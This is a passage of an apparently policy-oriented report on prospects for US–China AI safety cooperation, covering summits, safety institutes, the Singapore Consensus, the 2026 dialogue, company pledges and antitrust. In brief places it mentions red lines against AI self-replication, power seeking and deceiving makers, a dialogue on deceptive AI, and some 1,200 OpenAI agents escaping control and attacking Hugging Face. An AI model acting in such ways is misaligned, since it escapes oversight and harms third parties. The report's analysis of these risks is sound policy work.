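The British hosts limited the summit to frontier AI and concentrated on two dangers, deliberate misuse and loss of human control. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited China despite objections from some members of his own party, and Beijing sent its vice-minister of science and technology. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration. They agreed that the most advanced models could cause serious, even catastrophic harm, and promised to support an international network of safety research,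 but they did not list research topics, set a budget or appoint a committee. Nixon and Brezhnev had also promised cooperation before specialists chose most of the topics, but their governments set up joint commissions to approve projects.

The United States and China did not both sign at either of the next two summits. In Seoul in May 2024, China did not sign the ministers' statement on safety. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the final declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by Yaqi Li, a recent graduate in international relations, 61 countries and blocs signed the Paris declaration. India hosted the next summit in February 2026 and gave more attention to AI's economic and social benefits.

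### Bengio's report and the safety institutes

The Bletchley governments did start one piece of joint work, a review of the scientific evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and joint winner of the Turing Award, chaired it. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated advisers, as did the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD. The writers assessed published studies, as IPCC authors do, but no government had to approve the text. They published an interim version in May 2024, the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 and a second in February 2026.

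Bengio's team published its first full report nearly 15 months after the summit, while the IPCC's first report came 21 months after the panel's first meeting. The gap has since widened. The IPCC now takes five years or more to complete each full assessment, and Bengio's team also issued two short updates in late 2025. Governments do not approve the findings in this faster process, so they can more easily ignore them.

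Britain and the United States also set up government institutes to test frontier models, and other countries followed. In Seoul, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link these institutes, and the network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members agreed to work on research, testing, common guidance and help for countries with less expertise. In a trial, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model, partly to learn how small differences in method changed the scores. The Group of Scientific Experts had similarly used trials to improve its exchange of seismic data. However, its seismologists came from both Cold War blocs, whereas the institutes' network did not include China.

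The United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and that December the international network dropped "safety" from its name. China Focus interprets the new names as a move from managing a shared danger to seeking an advantage, though the institutes went on testing models. China had launched its own network in February 2025. It includes researchers from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, as well as two agencies with direct government ties. In 2025 the two networks had similar tasks but no common plan.

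### Scientists meet in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai

The International Dialogues on AI Safety began at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. The Safe AI Forum, an American organisation, convenes them. Participants have included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and, from China, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu. They attend as individuals and try to agree on a short statement at each meeting. In Beijing in March 2024, they named five "red lines" that no AI system should cross: copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, deceiving its makers, carrying out serious cyberattacks, and helping people build weapons of mass destruction.

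They went further in Venice that September. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, reproduces their three recommendations:

- Governments should agree on emergency measures and create an international body to bring their safety authorities together.
- A developer should have to show that its system will not cross a red line. For the most advanced systems, it should submit a safety case, a documented argument that the chance of harm is low, as engineers do in other dangerous industries.
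- Governments, companies and philanthropists should pay for independent research through global funds, which should eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development.

The third recommendation comes closest to a shared research agenda. The scientists wanted the funds to support methods that would let one country check another's claims about its AI systems without seeing its secrets. They could not raise such sums themselves.

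Gardels compares the dialogues with the Pugwash conferences, which followed a 1955 appeal by Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell. About thirty scientists from East and West attended the first conference, in Nova Scotia in 1957. Gardels credits Pugwash with influencing several arms-control treaties, but that influence is hard to separate from the work of official negotiators, who spent five years on the test ban of 1963. He is also connected to the dialogues, because he edits a magazine published by the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting. The comparison is still reasonable, because both groups produced ideas and personal contacts and left action to governments. China Focus adds that many of the AI scientists advise their own governments. The fourth meeting of the dialogues, in Shanghai in July 2025, dealt with AI systems that deceive people, and the fifth took place in London.

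### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore government organised the most detailed attempt to list research problems. On 26 April 2025 it convened more than 100 researchers, many of whom were in the city for a large machine-learning conference. The small planning committee included Bengio and Russell, as well as Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan of Tsinghua. The organisers started with the *International AI Safety Report*, circulated a draft and revised it using participants' comments. According to China Focus, 88 people from 11 countries signed the result, the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities.

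The document groups research problems into three areas:

- **Assessment** covers ways to measure a system's dangerous abilities and the harm it might do. It includes tests, audits and methods for forecasting what future systems will be able to do.
- **Development** covers ways to build systems that can be trusted from the start. Researchers have to specify what a system should do, train it to do that, and check that it does.
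- **Control** covers what people can do once a system is in use, such as monitoring it, correcting it or shutting it down. It also includes preparing society for failures.

The drafters expected any one safeguard to fail sometimes, so they wanted several layers. They also identified problems on which competitors could share results without giving up much advantage, comparing this to how rival aircraft manufacturers share safety information.

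The closest precedent for the Singapore document is Chapman's programme for the IGY, which also began as a list that scientists wrote and offered to governments. CSAGI, however, used an admission test to exclude some subjects, and it asked every country which stations it would run. The Singapore document covers most of AI safety and assigns none of the work, so a Chinese laboratory and an American one could both follow it for years without exchanging a result.

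### The United Nations panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI. Its 40 members serve as individuals, and no more than two may come from one country. The secretary-general proposed the members, and the Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members of GARP's organising committee also served as individuals, but they designed experiments. The UN panel is closer to the IPCC because it only assesses evidence, in a yearly summary that is not supposed to recommend policies.

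The American vote does not prevent American scientists from serving on the panel, but it makes Washington less likely to act on the panel's findings. Michael Kratsios, the White House science policy director, had already rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI at the UN Security Council in September 2025. According to China Focus, China had endorsed multilateral oversight, and both countries had reversed their positions of two years before.

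### Official contact, 2023–2025

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to government talks on AI when they met in California two weeks after the Bletchley summit. Officials met for one day in Geneva, on 14 May 2024. Diplomats and White House staff led the delegations, and neither side tried to write a research plan. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on China's access to technology. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was president.

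On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Each country benefits if the other keeps this promise, just as the United States benefited if the Soviet Union locked its warheads. The promise also required little of either government, because neither had said it wanted to let a machine make the decision, and they agreed on no way to verify compliance.

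A month later the two governments renewed their science and technology agreement for five years. Roach says the agreement excludes AI, and in practice he is right. The State Department said the renewed agreement covers only basic research and does not support work on critical and emerging technologies, which in Washington's definition include AI. Government institutes that test AI models therefore cannot rely on the agreement, though government weather and earthquake laboratories can use it.

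President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI safety within hours of taking office in January 2025. At a summit of Pacific countries that autumn, Xi proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. On the same trip, he and Trump agreed to a one-year trade truce but not to any joint work on AI.

### The 2026 dialogue and incident channel

Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* says that the two countries agreed at their presidents' Beijing summit in May 2026 to start a dialogue. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials supported the talks, arguing that Washington would learn about China's progress and weaknesses. Khrushchev's son gave much the same reason for his father's change of mind about a joint Moon flight.

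The first session took place on 20 September as part of trade talks in New York. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer represented the United States. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions the AI discussion in one sentence at the end. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a spokesman for China's commerce ministry calls the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism.

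After Trump and Xi met in Washington, each government published its own account of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The accounts agree on the main points, a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They use different names for the technology because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", the term Beijing kept. Neither account mentions joint research.

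The channel resembles the Cold War hotline more than any of the science programmes. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, gave the example of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, breaking into sensitive systems in the other country. The government responsible would then need to persuade its rival that nobody had ordered an attack. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, asked whether the text defines an "incident" and who would be at each end of the channel. A model theft, a break-in by a rogue agent and a market crash would each need different officials.

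Chinese commentators proposed filling in these details at the November dialogue. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed that the governments agree on how to grade risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to bring other countries into the discussion. It also quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thought his state could build trust with China before Washington did. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argued that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a system.

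Bessent's own list, in a speech on 10 November, came closest to research. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. Such an exchange could be difficult. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, describe AI model testing as an immature science, in which rewording a question slightly can change a model's score. Britain's institute says its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Two countries could therefore exchange results and still not know whether they had measured the same thing, as happened with the IGY's plankton data.

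### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the promise made in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it has a weaker basis because, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included it. In the Chinese account, Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

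Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. China threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the leaders had promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. It forecast more tension before the trade truce runs out in January.

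The truce matters to the AI talks because the same officials handle both. The Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN) said that the governments had set the next AI dialogue for 27 November and were preparing it through the trade mechanism. This gives the talks senior leaders and a regular timetable, but it also exposes them to disputes over chips or tariffs, just as the climate talks of 2022 were exposed to a dispute over Taiwan. Trump and Xi plan to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for him to approve the talks, but that an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

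### Proposals for an international laboratory

Other people have wanted more than talks, and have usually modelled their proposals on an existing institution, most often CERN. Chatham House, a British think tank, has set out what a "CERN for AI" would need, including its own data centres and special access to companies' newest models and training data. Such a centre could produce things that companies have little reason to fund, such as common tests of reliability and tools for auditors. The computer scientist Gary Marcus supports the idea because he thinks safety research exceeds the capacity of any one firm or nation. Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's safety institute, wants to remove the profit motive, and the computer scientist Holger Hoos hopes that the centre would attract talent from around the world.

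The main objection is that the laboratory would depend on companies for the systems it was meant to study. Companies would have to let outsiders examine, and perhaps copy, their most valuable models, which would increase the risk of theft. The laboratory's researchers would also work further from the engineers who know those models best. Supporters can reply that some research, such as work on how a model's internal calculations produce its answers, does not need the newest models. Using older models would reduce the risk of theft, but researchers might miss dangers that appear first in the newest systems.

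*International Institutions for Advanced AI* also used ITER as a model for its proposed AI Safety Project. Proposals based on ITER need to explain how they would avoid its delays. Chatham House partly answers this by arguing that a computing centre can grow much faster than a particle accelerator because it consists of many identical chips and servers. This avoids the problem of fitting unique parts together, but members would still have to agree on who hosts the machine, which took the ITER members years.

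A few proposals go further and would have the international laboratory build the most advanced AI itself. Scholefield and colleagues review three of them. Under Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could train models with more than 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would reserve training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations for a Multinational AGI Consortium. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would set the limit by the level of risk instead of the amount of computation.

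Companies already train models far above these limits. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. That is 20 times the Miotti and Wasil limit and 200 times Bilge's, so governments would have to take existing work away from their own firms. Supporters would answer that competition is the danger. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race to build AI more capable than humans could end in defeat, war or humans losing control. They also think China does not yet appear committed to such a race, which would make an agreement easier. But they recommend that the United States do safety work alone as well as with others, which does not require a joint laboratory.

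The paper that gives the figure for GPT-4 also proposes a project for the United States and its allies. A single training run in 2030 might need as much electricity as a city of a million people and require hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment, many times the cost of ITER. This is an argument for sharing the expense, but the partners would seek agreements with adversaries only after running a pilot, expanding it and absorbing other projects.

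An "IPCC for AI" would cost much less. A group that included the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Mustafa Suleyman proposed one in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. It would tell governments what scientists know and leave policy to the governments. Critics object that the IPCC's process is too slow for a technology that changes every few months. Bengio's short updates address this objection, and the UN panel is to report every year. The harder problem is that assessments depend on research done by others. The IPCC can draw on the WCRP's model experiments, but AI safety has no comparable programme.

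### Research ties during the political freeze

China Focus makes the fullest case that research cooperation continued through the worst period of official relations. Its main example is a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua that began in October 2019 and had held twelve rounds by 2026, through a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of American president. Two foundations funded the dialogue, which produced a glossary giving American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. The two institutions updated the glossary in January 2026. The Carnegie Endowment has also published research with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation. In March 2026, researchers from the Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare the rules each country applies to frontier AI.

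The essay gives three reasons for this resilience: the technical risks threaten both countries, no established international body assesses them, and the researchers know one another from earlier jobs. The first cannot be enough, because climate change also threatens both countries, yet the essay says official climate cooperation shrank sharply in Trump's first term. The second is weaker now that Bengio's report and the UN panel exist. Private funding is a better explanation, since no government had to approve the next meeting.

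Other evidence suggests that government programmes can last too, if people at home benefit from them. *Finding Safe Zones for Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the US–China Clean Energy Research Center, which began under President Barack Obama. Its work on capturing carbon dioxide from coal drew on research that the Department of Energy funded in places from West Virginia to New Mexico, so it had local supporters. The centre survived the tensions of Trump's first term but was not renewed after 2020. But the article, written under Biden, lists AI among technologies that might once have encouraged collaboration and now cause hostility, because countries can use them for weapons and spying.

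The cooperation that survived also consisted mostly of discussion. The examples in the China Focus essay are meetings, statements, a glossary and policy papers, with no joint experiments or shared test results. The essay acknowledges that this work rarely reaches American policymakers. There is no procedure for passing the glossary's definitions to the agency that writes American technical standards, and the think tanks that advise Congress on China mostly employ people outside this work. Chinese researchers are closer to their government, which gives them more influence at home but makes Western colleagues wonder whether their Chinese co-authors are giving their own opinions.

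Li wrote that the two governments might not agree on any framework for AI cooperation while Trump was in office, but they agreed on one within months. Trade officials negotiated it. The researchers had some contact with the process, since the Chinese commentary on the November talks drew on conversations with leading participants in the unofficial dialogues, but nobody has yet shown that the researchers' work shaped the framework's terms.

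## Private companies at the AI frontier

Most frontier AI models belong to companies, not to the governments that opened an AI dialogue in 2026. These companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. They also employ the researchers and own or rent the chips. In the earlier programmes, governments owned almost everything that mattered. The United States and the Soviet Union could launch IGY satellites because they had missiles, and ITER's members could promise magnets because they were paying for them.

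A national academy can therefore pledge little to a shared AI safety programme. In the 1950s the US National Academy of Sciences could plan a chain of weather stations and ask Congress to pay for it, but today it could study an unreleased model only if the owner agreed. By contrast, each CERN member state has one vote on a council, as Chatham House explains, and the council can decide how to use the accelerator because the members paid for it. A council for AI would need a law or a contract before it could decide anything about a company's data centre. Safety requirements already oblige aerospace companies to share information.

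### Comparing the sums

The American IGY grants of $43 million would be worth about $500 million today. This leaves out other countries' spending, the ships, aircraft and crews that the armed forces supplied, and the Vanguard satellite project, which cost over $100 million. Outside estimates of ITER's cost exceed €20 billion, spread over decades.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported after the first quarter. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. At $725 billion a year, the four companies would spend the equivalent of the American IGY grants in about six hours and of ITER's estimated cost in less than two weeks.

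The $725 billion pays for ordinary cloud computing and advertising as well as AI, and very little of it is for safety research. It also doesn't cover all the frontier developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computers. The companies hope to earn the money back, which nobody expected of the IGY. The American defence budget alone is larger than the four companies' planned spending. A government could easily pay for an AI safety programme on the scale of the IGY, but the money would not give its scientists access to the models.

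High costs brought ITER's partners together. AI developers, however, have so far raised the money they need from investors and cloud providers, so they have had no financial need to join with rivals, let alone rivals in another country.

### Trade secrets and state secrets

Officials classify information under government rules, and other officials can later declassify it, as they did with fusion. Under American rules, most classified documents are also due for automatic release after 25 years, although weapon designs are exempt.

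A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors don't know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The owner does not have to register it or justify the secrecy to anyone. A trade secret lasts until the owner publishes it, somebody leaks it or a competitor works it out, whereas a patent expires after about 20 years and requires the inventor to publish the invention. The Atomic Energy Commission had the job of asking whether to publish fusion research, but no official has that job for trade secrets.

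The most valuable secret in AI is a model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds. Anyone who copies them has the whole product, whereas a Soviet engineer could not build an Apollo spacecraft from drawings of its docking ring. In 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* used RAND's five-level security scale and found that no AI company had reached the third level, at which it could probably stop criminal syndicates or disloyal employees. This finding strengthens the objection that an international laboratory would make theft more likely.

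AI transparency laws generally let companies keep these secrets. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks but lets them remove trade secrets. They must explain each redaction and keep the full text for five years, but they never have to release it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive on slowing AI development, links to a redacted version of the company's August 2026 risk report.

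Trade secrets are easier to share than classified information because a company can decide to share one in an afternoon. It can also show a secret to an outsider under a confidentiality contract without losing legal protection. The contract protects the company only if courts enforce it, however, and an American company would probably have little confidence in suing a Chinese competitor over stolen model weights.

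### What companies have done together

In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and common practices. Amazon and Meta joined later. The companies and several charities set up a research fund of more than $10 million, and in 2025 the members agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models and threats to them.

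At the Seoul summit of May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. One of the companies, Zhipu AI, is Chinese. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a separate set of safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. The two sets of promises overlap, but neither includes joint work.

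OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models and published the results. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes. Neither company had to share its model weights, because each could send questions to the other's models over the internet. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to its models, saying that the team had broken a rule against using them to build competing products.

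In July 2026, staff at leading laboratories signed a letter acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* attributes the statement to the laboratories, but employees cannot make commitments on their employers' behalf.

That month OpenAI lost control of about 1,200 AI agents during a security test, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei cited the attack and the growing use of AI to build better AI, and called on companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could catch up. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* sets out his three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators the same access as employees. They would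 then agree on safety standards and limits with other companies in democratic countries. Finally, governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states.

Anthropic adopted the first step at once, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, notes that Amodei compared these evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Bank supervisors, however, have legal authority. An evaluator invited in by a company can learn far more than the British physicists did at the T-3 tokamak, but the company's terms determine how much the evaluator can publish. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out principles for legislation and described what Anthropic had done voluntarily.

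The American government has preferred voluntary arrangements. Officials met the main companies at the White House on 4 August, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy about rules they could not read. The next month, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. By contrast, CSAGI published its guides to data exchange.

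On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the controls each company should set up: internal safeguards to monitor what a model can do, an internal team to check the safeguards, an outside auditor to check them again, and a committee of independent directors to receive the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, so two companies could pass their audits under quite different tests. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set standards, which is the part of the accord closest to a shared agenda.

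| Arrangement | Legal force | Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | Voluntary membership | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Voluntary | Zhipu AI among the first 16 signatories |
| Chinese industry commitments, 2024 | Voluntary | All 17 signatories |
| OpenAI–Anthropic cross-testing, 2025 | A single exercise by agreement | None |
| Embedded evaluators, 2026 | Public pledges by individual companies | None |
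| White House accord, 2026 | No new regulatory requirements; "morally binding", according to Trump | None |

IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the accord, which states that over time it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws". At the signing event, Trump said the race with China would have a winner and a loser, and probably no second place.

### Competition law

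Academies could agree on a research plan without worrying about competition law, but companies that sell rival products cannot. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing and limits on output, without considering their purpose. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warns that a joint promise to slow AI development looks like a limit on output, so a court might refuse to consider the safety argument. A promise to fund safety research together, while each company sets its own timetable for AI development, would look much less like a limit on output.

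A group of subscribers to AI services sued within a week of Amodei's essay. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that the plaintiffs claim the chief executives agreed to reduce the value of what their customers pay for when they publicly supported the essay on 12 September. No court has accepted that claim, and a statement of support on social media is weak evidence of a contract. But plaintiffs who win such cases can recover three times their losses, so company lawyers have to take the risk seriously.

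The companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, suspected that they wanted to keep out new competitors. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. Most of the competition lawyers and economists surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed one, though many wanted the agencies to issue guidance. One of them pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

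Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* gives the recent example of European carmakers, which worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion for that agreement, though their joint engineering was legal.

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* makes much the same distinction for AI. In 2014 the American agencies said companies could normally share technical information about cyberattacks, and AI companies could probably share reports of incidents, weaknesses and defences on the same basis. Discussing release dates, training budgets and model capabilities is riskier. The risk in discussing capabilities complicates safety research, because a test for dangerous abilities shows a competitor what a model can do. Testing models already on sale, as OpenAI and Anthropic did,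 avoids most of this difficulty, but the results arrive after the public has been exposed to the model.

Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan on antitrust grounds, and the department replies in a business review letter. *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026) reports that the department relaunched this service in July 2026 and in August withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987. These letters don't stop private lawsuits or bind other countries. Even so, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the competition lawyer Miller thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over exemptions suggests. He is probably right about research. Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a joint slowdown, but joint research on most of the problems in the Singapore Consensus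 would pass antitrust review.

### What investors expect

Companies must also answer to shareholders. Anthropic and OpenAI filed confidentially for stock market listings in the summer of 2026, at valuations that Clubic puts at $1 trillion or more. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, sees a conflict in Anthropic calling for restraint while it prepares a listing and tells investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. He doubts that the industry should police itself.

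Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, takes the opposite view, that companies have enough reason to fix their models because customers will not buy a dangerous product. This incentive works best for faults that customers notice. A model that helps one user in ten million to design a pathogen may satisfy all the others, and most of the harm from an epidemic would fall on people outside the company that made it.

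Governments paid for the geophysicists' work and did not require it to make a profit, so CSAGI could ask for 18 months of readings from an island of little other interest. A company can justify safety work that makes its product more reliable or protects its reputation, but it finds it harder to justify giving the results to a competitor.

### Chinese firms and open models

China's leading AI developers are mostly private too. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba has shareholders around the world. But the Chinese state has more ways to direct them than Washington has with American firms. Companies must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering a chatbot to the public. A 2017 law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and large firms have Communist Party committees. Beijing could therefore bring a company into a joint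 programme fairly quickly, but its partners would then have the same doubts Western physicists had about Soviet colleagues. The comparison with the Soviet Union is imperfect, though, because Chinese developers compete with one another for customers and staff, while Soviet institutes belonged to the state.

ICSU tried to be a neutral go-between, but American companies are not neutral. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, told a Senate committee that the company bars access from China and from majority Chinese-owned firms in any country. Anthropic has also argued that democracies must lead in AI. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants limits on chip sales to China to continue during any slowdown, so that Beijing cannot overtake the United States. China Daily compared his plan to a club that writes its rules before announcing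 the guest list.

Openly released models avoid some of these barriers. Alibaba, DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, as do some American companies. Anyone can download these models, so researchers in rival countries can run the same tests on the same system without sharing secrets or asking permission. The Meta model in the safety institutes' 2024 trial was openly released.

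Open release does not require cooperation, however, and each side can use it to compete with the other. In 2025 the American institute tested DeepSeek's models and reported that they were less secure and less capable than American ones. A developer cannot recall weights it has published, and users can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards. Open models also usually trail the best closed ones, so a joint programme limited to them would have the same drawback as one that used older models.

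### Private partners in earlier programmes

Private firms also built much of the equipment for Cold War science programmes, so private ownership of frontier AI is only a partial break with that period. The Martin Company built the Vanguard rocket, and Rockwell built the Apollo spacecraft and its docking module. Private funders sometimes supported work that governments would not. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the first Pugwash conference, and an American environmental group arranged the seismic stations in Kazakhstan in 1986.

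Martin and Rockwell worked to government orders, and the government owned what they delivered, so they are a weak precedent for companies that build AI for their own customers. The environmental group is a closer precedent because it acted on its own initiative, but it had no product to protect and wanted the results to be public.

Companies also have international ties that Cold War laboratories lacked. Microsoft has run a research laboratory in Beijing since 1998, and many researchers at American AI firms studied in China. Chinese and American teams present papers at the same conferences, and DeepSeek published the method behind one of its main models in *Nature* in 2025. In 1955, a Soviet physicist needed the Party's permission to do any of this. These contacts spread ideas quickly, though companies tend to publish less about their newest models.

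States can also compel companies. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents, and it applies to any firm that sells in Europe, including Chinese ones. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield argues that governments could let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if the companies accept oversight. He thinks this is practical because only five to ten companies matter at the frontier, and one to three firms control each of many steps in chip production. Regulators could eventually approve each large training run in advance, as they already do with rocket launches.

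Governments can also make contracts with companies. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their major models before and after release. It can therefore study systems it doesn't own and could compare its methods with those of Chinese testers, but showing them an unreleased American model or detailed test results would probably still require the company's consent.

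## Which conditions are missing for frontier AI

Private ownership is one of several differences between frontier AI and the subjects that Cold War rivals studied together. Seven conditions helped the earlier programmes:

- The rivals studied something that was not itself one of their secrets.
- They could advance the research without making each other more powerful.
- They had a unit of exchange that both sides could share and count.
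- Their leaders backed the work for long enough.
- Nobody expected to make money from the subject soon.
- They had time to organise before the subject changed.
- They agreed that the problem was real.

No programme met all seven, so the absence of one does not rule out cooperation.

### An object outside the rivals' secrets

IGY scientists studied the atmosphere, which no government could hide. The object of study in frontier AI is usually itself secret, because the newest models are products and their owners guard the weights.

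Openly released models are a partial substitute for the best closed ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of the 2025 list, puts them 3 to 12 months behind, depending on the ability. Models with that lag are good enough for studying many questions, such as how easily a user can remove a model's safeguards.

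Researchers can also study what AI does in the world. The 2026 edition adds a fourth area, societal resilience, which includes tracking incidents, tracing AI-generated images and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Researchers in rival countries can record a wave of fake images without a company's permission, though they may need the company's logs to learn which model produced them.

Nuclear test detection is another precedent, because each side measured the other's explosions without seeing inside the bombs. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites the 1988 experiment and argues that verification technology encourages cooperation because every country gains when others adopt the same standard. But the expertise it lists is in Britain, the United States and France, which are allies.

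### Safety research that does not add to power

The Apollo–Soyuz engineers agreed on the shape of the docking guides but kept their manufacturing methods to themselves. AI safety research is harder to divide this way, because a method that makes a model safer can also make it a better product. Bucknall and colleagues therefore examine which kinds of safety research are least dangerous for rivals to share.

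They consider four risks. Joint work might advance the abilities of AI systems everywhere, or help a rival more than the country in the lead. It might reveal sensitive information, as when researchers need to know the weak points of a country's networks to estimate the damage an AI cyberattack could do. A partner might also use its access to cause harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software. They then look for these risks in four areas of research.

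| Area | Why rivals might share it | What could go wrong |
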